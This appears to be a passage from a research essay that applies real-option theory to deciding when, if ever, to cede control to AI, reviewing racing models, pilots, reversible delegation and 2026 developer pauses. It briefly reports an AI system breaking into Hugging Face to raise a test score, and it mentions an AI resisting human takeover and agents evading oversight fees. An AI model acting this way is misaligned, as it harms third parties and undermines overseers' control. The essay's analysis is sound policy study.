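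Tan calls the range of prizes that produces this behaviour the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 12.5 to 37.5, and raising the loss from a disaster to 1,000 extends it to 262.5. So an accident that made everyone fear AGI more would not slow the race by itself. It could even speed it up if each player thinks it is the more careful one. A player that gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70% sees an extra benefit of 10 in going first, which is the ten-point difference in risk multiplied by a disaster loss of 100. That benefit covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for any prize.

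This result depends on each player assuming that, if it waits, its rival will deploy. If both wait, each gets 0, which is better than −6, so a player that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their players have not yet started racing, whereas the players in Tan's model already have.

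The model also leaves out the value of waiting. Tan compares the players with a planner who counts both players' losses and deploys once expected benefits equal expected costs, which is the textbook rule and amounts to an option multiple of 1. In the example, the planner deploys when the prize reaches 62.5. At a prize of 65, deploying immediately would gain 2. But if another year of research would raise the chance of safety from 80% to 85%, deploying a year later would gain about 15, so the planner should wait. Tan leaves valuing this option to future research.

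Tan proposes two ways to make the players as cautious as the planner. A regulator could make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice the disaster's cost to each player, or a treaty could guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, that share would have to be 40%. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks smaller liabilities would still help.

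### When a rival responds to restraint

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a more dangerous technology makes firms stop sooner. Two firms keep improving their technology until they decide to stop, and stopping is final. The yearly risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever rises as the leading firm advances. This risk comes only from developing the technology, so once both have stopped, they can safely keep selling what they have built.

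A firm gains by continuing development as long as another year would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the yearly risk of disaster. Beyond a certain point, each firm would rather stop if its rival did the same. If the firms can observe each other perfectly, one that stops at this point knows the other will follow, so neither goes any further. Stopping therefore ends the danger, whereas holding back in Tan's race achieves nothing because the rival deploys anyway.

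Competition can still take the firms very far. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if we read its unit of time as a year, has these features:

- Better technology raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30% a year.
- In a close race, pulling ahead of the rival would add another 50 points by winning its customers.
- The risk of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year.

Both firms pursue the extra 50 points, but neither gets them while the other keeps up. The limit comes after about 3.5 years, when the yearly risk reaches 80%, and by then there is a 78% chance that the disaster has happened. If the firms always split the market evenly, they would stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster. Doubling the initial risk shortens the limit from 3.5 years to 1.7. Fudenberg and Koh assumed these parameters to illustrate the model rather than estimating them.

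The outcome is much worse if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Below a certain level of transparency, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops is left behind while the danger continues. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that its rival would never stop. But faster detection doesn't always help, because when firms trust each other moderately, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

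The firms in the *Racing to Ruin* model know the risk at every stage, so they have nothing to learn, and they cannot pause and resume later. The paper therefore explains when competitors could agree to stop, but it doesn't measure the value of a delay.

### Learning by waiting and learning by limited use

The value of a delay depends on what people would learn from it. They may learn by waiting, because research continues or others try the technology first, or they may learn only by using the technology themselves, at least on a small scale.

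Suppose a government is considering handing a task to AI permanently. The handover is equally likely to gain $300 million or lose $200 million, and the interest rate is 10%. The government could also run a one-year pilot for $20 million. In today's money, its choices are worth:

| | Hand over now | Wait a year | Run a pilot for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting is enough to reveal the answer | $50 million | $136 million | $116 million |
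| Only a pilot reveals the answer | $50 million | $45 million | $116 million |

Handing over control now is never the best choice, but if only a pilot can reveal the answer, waiting without one is the worst. If we can learn by waiting, that is a reason to delay everything. When we learn from limited use instead, there is reason to start small and delay only the permanent step.

A pilot is worth less if it can miss problems. If a failing system had an even chance of passing, the pilot would be worth $71 million. This is a concern with AI because some failures may appear only when a system runs at full scale. The calculation also assumes that the government can end the pilot.

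Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a new technology that speeds up productivity growth in many sectors but may turn out to be open to disastrous misuse. Society learns about the risks over time, and if the technology does prove dangerous, some sectors that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. They find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the damage from misuse would be proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth calls for slower adoption. One explanation is that faster growth puts more of the benefits in the future, so a year's delay loses a smaller share of the total (a lower δ in the option formula). Firms that don't bear all the damage will adopt the technology too quickly.

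Tan also assumes that safety improves with time, but only if someone spends that time on safety research. If every laboratory spent six months making AI more capable, people would learn far less about how to control it.

### Pilots and full commitment

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares a company's options of installing an AI system now, running a pilot, or waiting for better models. The company cannot recover the cost of installing the system. A system installed now also benefits from only part of any later progress in AI, because the company has built it around today's models. A pilot earns nothing directly, but the company learns from it how to prepare data, check the AI's work and train staff.

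Tewari's numerical example has no currency. If one unit is $1 million, the full system costs $2 million and the pilot $120,000. AI capability is 1 today, and the three choices are worth:

| Expected capability next period | Share of progress that a system installed now captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −$98,000 | $117,000 | $14,000 |
| 1.8 | 80% | $358,000 | $117,000 | $14,000 |
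| 2.4 | 20% | $16,000 | $726,000 | $160,000 |
| 2.4 | 90% | $947,000 | $726,000 | $160,000 |

When expected capability rises from 1.8 to 2.4, every choice becomes more valuable, but the pilot gains the most, at $609,000. Even a system that captured all the progress would gain only $570,000. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay full deployment. Greater uncertainty about progress also favours the pilot and waiting, because the company can still decide not to deploy if AI falls short of expectations.

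We can convert these results into option multiples. Deploying now is the best choice only if its benefits exceed the $2 million cost by at least the value of the best alternative. With an expected capability of 2.4, a company that could only deploy or wait would need benefits of $2.16 million, a multiple of 1.08. If it could also run a pilot, it would need $2.73 million, a multiple of 1.36. A good pilot therefore gives the company a reason to begin, but also increases the benefits it should require before deploying fully.

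Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, describes the inputs behind the multiples of 1.08 and 1.36 as illustrative, so the multiples are not estimates for real companies. In the model, a company always learns a known amount from the pilot, and it learns how to use AI well, not whether AI is safe. The closest thing to evidence that Tewari cites is a study by Gandhi and colleagues (2026), which found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after the launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that firms valued the option to wait.

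People who wait for information also depend on what AI developers choose to publish. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models a developer that can improve its product with a cheap, easily reversed patch or with a "pivot", such as switching to a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. The developer privately observes how well its product is doing and controls how often it publishes performance and safety results. Its best policy is to release a patch when the product's condition falls to a lower threshold and a pivot when it rises to an upper one.

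The developer also does best to stop publishing briefly just before a major release. If Buhai is right, outsiders will learn least just before the least reversible step. The theory is fully analytical and Buhai does not estimate the size of this effect, but does explain how researchers could look for it in developers' release notes and evaluation reports.

### Delegation that people can take back

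*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) considers a supervisor who can switch a project between human direction and a fully autonomous AI. Human direction costs more but allows closer checking. Each switch incurs a fee, and only that fee and any damage already done are irreversible. The key assumption is that AI errors come in clusters, because an agent that makes one mistake may base its next steps on it. The supervisor therefore uses the recent history of errors to decide when to take over.

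Yan and colleagues tested this assumption on coding sessions in which they had labelled the errors, and on 9,017 decisions by AI agents, of which 270 were failures. In both datasets, knowing about earlier errors improved predictions of later ones. Of the recent models described here, only theirs is fitted even partly to data on AI systems. They assumed the rest of the model, including the costs and the effect of human checking, and their results about control come from simulations.

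In those simulations, the best amount of human control varied widely. When the AI started in charge, the learned policy gave humans control 46% of the time in the base case. This fell to 1% when errors were half as likely to trigger more errors, and rose to 74% when they were 1.5 times as likely to. Raising the fixed cost of human direction from 25% below its base value to 25% above it cut the human share from 76% to 14%.

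A higher switching fee favoured whichever was in charge at the start, whether human or AI. Davis and Cairns similarly found that even a small loss on each switch makes a firm wait for larger changes before it acts. The higher the fee for taking back control, the more errors a supervisor will tolerate before doing so.

The simulations also compare reversible with permanent delegation, which makes them more relevant to ceding control than the other models. Yan and colleagues score each policy on the quality of the project, its costs and its risks:

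| Start | No switching | Switching allowed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in charge | −98.1 | −93.6 | 4.5 |
| Human in charge | −96.0 | −94.7 | 1.4 |

Being able to switch was worth about three times as much when the AI started in charge. However, the scores combine quality, costs and risks using assumed weights, so we can't convert the 4.5 into a multiple of any cost. The supervisor also never loses the ability to take over. The gain from switching would be smaller if the AI resisted or the human had forgotten how to do the work.

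### Delays in late 2026

AI developers have begun to delay some of their own work. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Altman said a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. An AI system had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, putting off training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay affects pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the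 files someone would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable, and this period could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Separately, the company has paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

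These measures postpone dangerous capabilities only briefly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, forecasts a median setback of only two to three days from the six-week training delay, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

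A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. Lifland also modelled the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
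|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland assumes that developers apply the waiting period for as long as progress is rapid, and the resulting figures are medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

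Two to three days is a disappointing result if the purpose of the training delay is to postpone danger. But if Anthropic uses the six weeks well, society gets six weeks of extra work on security and alignment and loses only a few days of progress. Anthropic itself could lose much more, since Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The two measures also allow different kinds of learning. During the training delay, Anthropic can improve its security and methods, but it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The 14-day rule lets the company study the new model and use it for other work, so it can learn from limited use.

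Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. If AI needs six more generations to reach the most dangerous level, as Häggström optimistically assumes, the waits would total only 84 days. Häggström wants development to stop, while Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

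In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends this with hypothetical odds: if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. The same reasoning makes Tan's players race harder when each believes it is the safer one.

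These decisions postpone development rather than set a value on ceding control to AI, and Anthropic expects to start training in January. We also cannot work out a required multiple from the length of the delays, because Anthropic has not said what it expected to gain or lose by waiting.

Developers may also want to wait longer than competition allows. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that society may need "the option to buy time". They say the world still lacks the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

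## Whether the business figures carry over to ceding control to AI

Option multiples from the business evidence include 1.36 for a permanent income at the average corrected hurdle rate, about 1.4 for gas wells, and 2 in the theory's base case. None of these figures was developed with a handover of authority in mind. Borrowing one of them is still reasonably arguable, but most of the factors that determine the multiple have not been measured for ceding control to AI.

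### The case for a multiple

McDonald begins with a manager who can build a $500 million factory now or later. If the factory is worth $500.001 million, the textbook rule is to build it now for an expected gain of $1,000. Finance students often find this troubling but struggle to explain why, and the theory of waiting justifies their unease.

A government would make the same mistake if it permanently handed its tax system to AI because the expected gains slightly exceeded the expected losses, when it could have waited and learned something useful first. This argument doesn't depend on precise inputs.

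Business practice points in the same direction. On average, people who spend a company's money require more than break-even, though surveys and drilling records don't show how much of this caution is due to irreversibility.

A rough rule can also work well. In the standard model, a fixed multiple of 1.5 kept most of the option's value for a wide range of projects. McDonald also combined that multiple with a 20% hurdle rate, following whichever was stricter. Except at the lowest volatility, the combined rule kept at least 85% of the value, and usually 95% or more.

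Stating a number also lets people see whether they disagree. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies Dixit and Pindyck's theory to decisions such as choosing a cancer patient's treatment, and concludes that irreversible choices demand a "substantially elevated threshold for action". One reader might take this to mean a multiple of 1.1 and another a multiple of 10, without either noticing the difference. If someone proposes a multiple of 2, opponents can ask how much volatility and how much loss from waiting it assumes.

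Li also argues that AI systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early, but this is true only of systems that compare acting now with never acting. The widget calculation also maximises expected value, and waiting comes out ahead because it is included as an option.

### What each term would stand for

The Oklahoma gas wells have a reasonable figure for every term in the formula. Ceding control does not:

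| Term | Gas well | Ceding control to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value, V | $6.66 million on average, estimated from a neighbouring well's output and gas futures | The total benefit of the handover, which nobody can buy or sell |
| Irreversible cost, I | $4.74 million for drilling | What people permanently give up, which may include no money |
| Volatility, σ | Traders' forecasts, taken from option prices | How much the estimated benefit changes from year to year, which nobody has recorded |
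| Cost of waiting, δ | 10% a year, at a 10% discount rate with no growth | The share of the benefit lost per year, which depends on whose benefit counts |
| Holder of the option | The firm with the drilling rights | No single person or institution |

The multiple already measures the value of being able to change course later, so that value should be left out of I. In the widget example, the $386 option is an extra cost on top of the $800 factory, and including it in the $800 would count it twice. That leaves I to cover only what people would lose even if the handover went as planned, such as skills or a political voice that they value for their own sake.

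For a narrow task, this cost could be close to zero. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models an organisation that gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, is cheaper after allowing for risk. Once AI becomes cheaper, the task stays with AI as long as human costs stay fixed and switching costs are negligible. The change lasts even though nobody has spent money they can't recover. It could still reverse if people improved their skills, AI became riskier or regulators stepped in.

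The option formula breaks down when I is zero. The threshold of twice I is then also zero, so any positive benefit would justify an immediate handover, even if the real danger was what the AI might do ten years later.

Volatility is easy to confuse with disagreement. If one expert expects a great benefit, another expects a disaster, and neither changes their mind for ten years, their estimates have no volatility and waiting would have taught them nothing. Researchers could start to measure σ by asking the same experts for a valuation every year.

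At least some data is available on what is lost by waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, many of whom might live far longer if superintelligent AI cured diseases and ageing. It assumes that the average person has 40 years left. At a constant death rate, 2.5% of people would die during each year of delay. Using this 2.5% as δ, with an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, gives a multiple of 2.8.

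But Bostrom also notes that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. Using 0.8% for δ raises the multiple to about 8.

Counting future generations can raise the multiple much further. In a 2024 discussion on *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), a thread on a forum for effective altruists, Emre Kaplan argued for taking more time before training the most powerful systems. Kaplan thought that raising the chance of an excellent future by 2% mattered far more than reaching it ten years sooner. On that view, a year's delay loses well under 0.2% of the total benefit, and the multiple at 0.2% is already about 30. The difference between 2.8 and 30 depends mainly on how much weight future people get, which no study of hurdle rates can settle.

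Another problem is that no single party holds the option. Tewari cites a warning by Adner and Levinthal that a series of decisions is a real option only if someone has a credible right to act later, limited losses, and a meaningful decision to make at that point. A firm with drilling rights easily meets these conditions, but a government considering a handover may not, because, as Bostrom points out, nobody fully controls when advanced AI arrives. The government could decide to wait and then find that its banks and hospitals had already handed over control.

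### A grid of multiples

The inputs in this grid are illustrative, with the interest rate fixed at 4%:

| Cost of waiting δ | σ = 20% | σ = 40% | σ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4 | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| 4% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 1.08 | 1.30 | 1.65 |

A δ of 2% might suit benefits that would last for generations, while 30% might suit an emergency, such as a pandemic that AI could help stop. The largest multiple is 11 times the smallest, and nobody has evidence that would rule out either.

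The figure two appears twice in the grid, once where volatility and the cost of waiting are both low and once where both are higher. It is no more significant than the other figures.

Even a high multiple can permit enormous risks if the estimated benefit is large enough. In Bostrom's simplest model, people can keep their 40 remaining years or launch superintelligence at once. If the launch succeeds, death rates stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old and people live for another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. The launch increases life expectancy when:

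(1 − risk of death) × 1,400 > 40

The break-even risk is about 97%. If we treat the 40 years as the irreversible loss and require a multiple of 2, the acceptable risk falls only to 94%. With a multiple of 11.8, the highest in the grid, the acceptable risk is still 66%.

In Bostrom's later models, AI can become safer during a delay, and in many of them waiting is the better choice. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. These models are more informative than a fixed multiple because they include the safety gained by waiting.

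### When losses exceed the cost

Because the option formula caps the loss at I, it makes more sense for a handover to compare expected gains with expected losses directly.

Suppose a handover will turn out either well or badly. Each year, there is a chance q that people learn which it will be, early enough to cancel a bad one. Each year of delay also reduces the value of any eventual handover, including its losses, by a share d. If A is the expected gain and B the expected loss, the choices are worth:

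handing over now: A − B

waiting a year, then handing over unless the answer is bad: (1 − d) × [A − (1 − q)B]

Handing over now is better only if:

A/B > 1 + q(1 − d)/d

This gives the following required ratios of expected gains to expected losses:

| Yearly chance of a usable answer, q | d = 2% | d = 4% | d = 10% | d = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
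| 10% | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 25.5 | 13 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 50 | 25 | 10 | 3.3 |

A disaster ten times as bad requires ten times the expected gain. The wait can still be short when the required ratio is high. If people have a 50% chance of getting an answer each year, they will wait two years on average. Bostrom similarly finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier launch, because people get the improvement soon if progress is fast and gain little by waiting if it is slow.

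Some people would treat a loss such as human extinction as infinite, so no finite gain could outweigh it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, doubt that the risks of advanced AI are "more infinite" than its benefits, since AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both are infinite, their ratio is meaningless. A multiple is useful only for losses that people are willing to weigh against gains, and according to Castro, Amodei holds that the loss of self-determination isn't one of them.

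The chance of learning something useful may also change quickly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses during a period of very rapid AI progress. A one-month pause at the start reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.117, which would raise a 50% chance of avoiding disaster to about 56%. If developers moved their research computing to safety work during the pause, the reduction would be 0.255, raising the same 50% chance to about 65%. An ordinary pause that starts after month 16 does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and little future risk is left to prevent. In that scenario, any single multiple would be too low at the start or too high at the end.

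### A single choice with many people at risk

Managers can learn which rules of thumb work only by making many similar decisions. A company that makes 100 separate investments, each with a 10% chance of total failure, can expect about ten to fail and will learn from them. A society that permanently hands control to AI with the same odds has a 10% chance of losing everything it staked.

But the value of waiting doesn't depend on repeating the decision. The widget factory is a single decision, and waiting is still worth $86 more than building.

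But averages are less persuasive when a choice is made only once. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, although the average outcome is the same as what they have now. When Bostrom's model includes mild risk aversion of this kind, the best delays get longer. So for a one-off choice, the required multiple should probably be higher than the formula gives.

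People also differ in how long they can wait. A person with five years left has about a 20% chance of dying during each year of delay, and a person with 60 years left has about a 1.7% chance. If each cares only about their own survival, we can use these rates as δ. With the same interest rate and a volatility of 20%, the multiple is then 1.1 for the first person and 4 for the second. Bostrom therefore expects old, sick and poor people to have more reason to favour an early launch. Any multiple for a whole population depends on a judgement about how to weigh these interests.

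The people who decide may also bear only a small part of the loss. If a handover has an expected gain of $100 billion and an equal expected loss, a company that would receive 10% of the gain and suffer 1% of the loss compares $10 billion with $1 billion. It could require its expected gain to be at least five times its expected loss and still go ahead, even though the handover has no net expected value to society.

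Even a decision maker who would die in a disaster may take too much risk. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Applying the multiple to everyone's gains and losses would correct the calculation, but it wouldn't give the decision maker a right to gamble with other people's lives.

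### Whether people could use what they learn

In the ratio above, q is the chance that people learn the answer and can still act on it. Suppose researchers have a 50% chance each year of finding out whether a handover would be safe, but governments would manage to act on the finding only one time in five. Then q is 10% rather than 50%, and if the yearly loss from waiting is 4%, the required ratio falls from 13 to 3.4.

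This result is awkward because a society with weak institutions seems to need less caution, since waiting is less useful to people who can't act on what they learn. Weak institutions may also make a bad handover more likely or more harmful, which would raise the expected loss. Even so, the calculation still gives such a society a reason to improve its ability to respond before it relies on waiting.

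Tran (2026) examines that ability in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 references on technology and government. Tran distinguishes between the authority to correct a decision and a workable alternative. A ministry may have every legal right to leave its cloud provider, but leaving could mean rewriting software, moving huge datasets and retraining staff. Similarly, regulators may have strong powers but too few qualified people to use them. Tran also compares published indicators for the United States, China and France and finds that they leave both correction and practical exit largely unmeasured, so there is no good data on the most important input to a decision about waiting.

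Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built human-level AI, when researchers can test the real system. Some people therefore want to pause only at that point. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that a pause would be harder to achieve then than now. If both are right, waiting until then improves the chance of learning but reduces the chance of acting on what is learned, and it isn't clear which change is larger.

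### Control that passes in small steps

A firm knows the day it pays for a factory. Bostrom assumes a single launch date for simplicity, but acknowledges that superintelligence may instead arrive through many small advances and deployments. If people lose control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues warn and *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) also argues, they may never face a choice to which they could apply the multiple.

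Testing each step separately can miss most of the cost. Suppose a hospital hands ten tasks to AI one at a time and gains $3 million from each handover. Each handover also leaves fewer staff who can check the AI, so each adds a larger permanent loss than the one before. The total loss after n handovers is $0.5 million × n², so the first costs $0.5 million, the second $1.5 million and the third $2.5 million. A manager who assumes that every handover costs as much as the first expects each to gain six times its cost and approves all ten, which together gain $30 million but lose $50 million.

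With a required multiple of 2, the hospital stops after the second handover, but only if someone keeps a running total of the losses.

In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) builds this kind of running total into a proposed insurance scheme for AI agents. An agent would pay a fee before any action with outside effects, such as making a payment. The fee reflects how much riskier the action is than a safe default, such as drafting the payment for a person to approve. Chen proves that splitting an action into smaller ones doesn't reduce the total fee, because the total depends only on the agent's exposure at the start and the end.

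The proof holds only within one set of accounts. An agent could still avoid fees by spreading its actions across several companies, unless the insurer tracks those actions together. For ceding control to AI, such tracking would require adding up handovers across a whole economy, and no institution has that job.

Chen also derives an "irreversible authority premium". An action has a positive premium if it could cause a loss that no later action can fully undo, and if the insurer's measure of risk registers that loss. The size of the premium depends on the safe default, the measure of risk and the range of models that the insurer considers plausible. Chen's theorem therefore supports charging extra for irreversible authority, but it doesn't give a universal figure such as 2.

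### Which act is the irreversible one?

People have used option value to argue both for delaying AI and for delaying laws about AI. Kaplan argued for delaying AI on the grounds that the changes it brings are very likely to be irreversible and people are still learning about it. Barnett replied that all actions are irreversible in a sense, and that Kaplan's argument would favour delaying every large change, as it would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress.

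Another participant, Michael_PJ, answered that people at the time could not have used what they would have learned by delaying it. If they could have, caution might have been right, even though we now know that things went well overall. In terms of the ratio above, q was close to zero, so the required ratio was close to 1. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* similarly advises people to act now if an action seems good and they don't expect to learn much by waiting.

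So option value counts most against changes that are hard to undo, that can be postponed with little loss, and that we can learn about in time. Barnett would probably dispute that AI can be postponed with little loss. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026), the case for speeding up rests largely on faster medical progress and greater prosperity for billions of people alive today. Delaying these benefits is a loss that should be counted against waiting, which lowers the multiple.

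Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies the theory to regulators instead. A regulator can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it understands the problem, so a new law has to be worth more than the flexibility it uses up. Rinehart adds that the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law and the courts, so waiting to pass new laws doesn't leave AI ungoverned.

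Passing a law is easier to reverse than ceding control to AI. A legislature that regrets a law still has the authority to repeal it, and can write an expiry date into it from the start. An expiry date for AI control is little use if people can no longer enforce it. Laws can still be hard to undo, however. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation tends to persist, and Bostrom fears that a short pause on AI could become a permanent ban. A bad law can also do permanent harm while it is in force.

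Rinehart also argues that detecting existential risks matters more than preventing them. But detection helps only if the warning comes while people can still respond, and after an irreversible handover they may be unable to.

Estimates of the cost of a temporary restriction can be too high if they leave out option value. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) uses the McDonald and Siegel formula to study product launches that a restriction postpones. A firm that would have launched at once loses less than the textbook method gives, because it can still cancel if the product's value falls during the delay. For a project that costs $100 and whose value has just reached the base-case threshold of $200, a one-year delay costs about $2.30, compared with $3.90 by the textbook method.

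Whether to wait depends on speed as well as reversibility. In a climate example in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but they should act early if they learn slowly and a tipping point is close. The equivalent comparison for AI laws is between how fast regulators learn and how fast AI systems gain authority that people can't take back.

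To avoid choosing between early laws and waiting, Winter and Bullock propose that governments hold off on strict rules for now but spend heavily on expert staff, secure testing and access to information. They argue that this preparation takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues for making it possible to restrain AI development if stronger evidence of danger appears. Both proposals would increase the chance that people can act on what they learn, and so make waiting more valuable.

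### Uses that survive

The multiples still work as a check on break-even reasoning. If someone argues for a permanent handover because AI has become slightly better than people at a task, it is fair to ask what another year of testing would reveal and what would be lost by waiting. The advocate may have a good answer, for instance that people are dying in the meantime and further tests would add little.

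They can also expose hidden assumptions if we run the calculation backwards. Suppose someone believes that the expected gains from a handover are twice the expected losses. If a year's delay costs 4% of the value, going ahead now is the best choice only if the yearly chance of a usable answer is below about 4.2%. If the gains are three times the losses, the limit is about 8.3%. People may find it easier to argue about whether a year of trials has a 4% or a 40% chance of settling the matter than about whether the gains are twice the losses.

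The same test applies to people who want to wait. If they can't describe what they expect to learn, or who would act on it, their q may be close to 1%. At a 4% cost of waiting, the gains would then need to be only 1.24 times the losses.

A grid shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. If a proposed handover passes at every plausible combination of inputs, or fails at all of them, the choice is clear whatever the exact multiple. If the result varies between cells, the grid at least shows which estimate needs more work.
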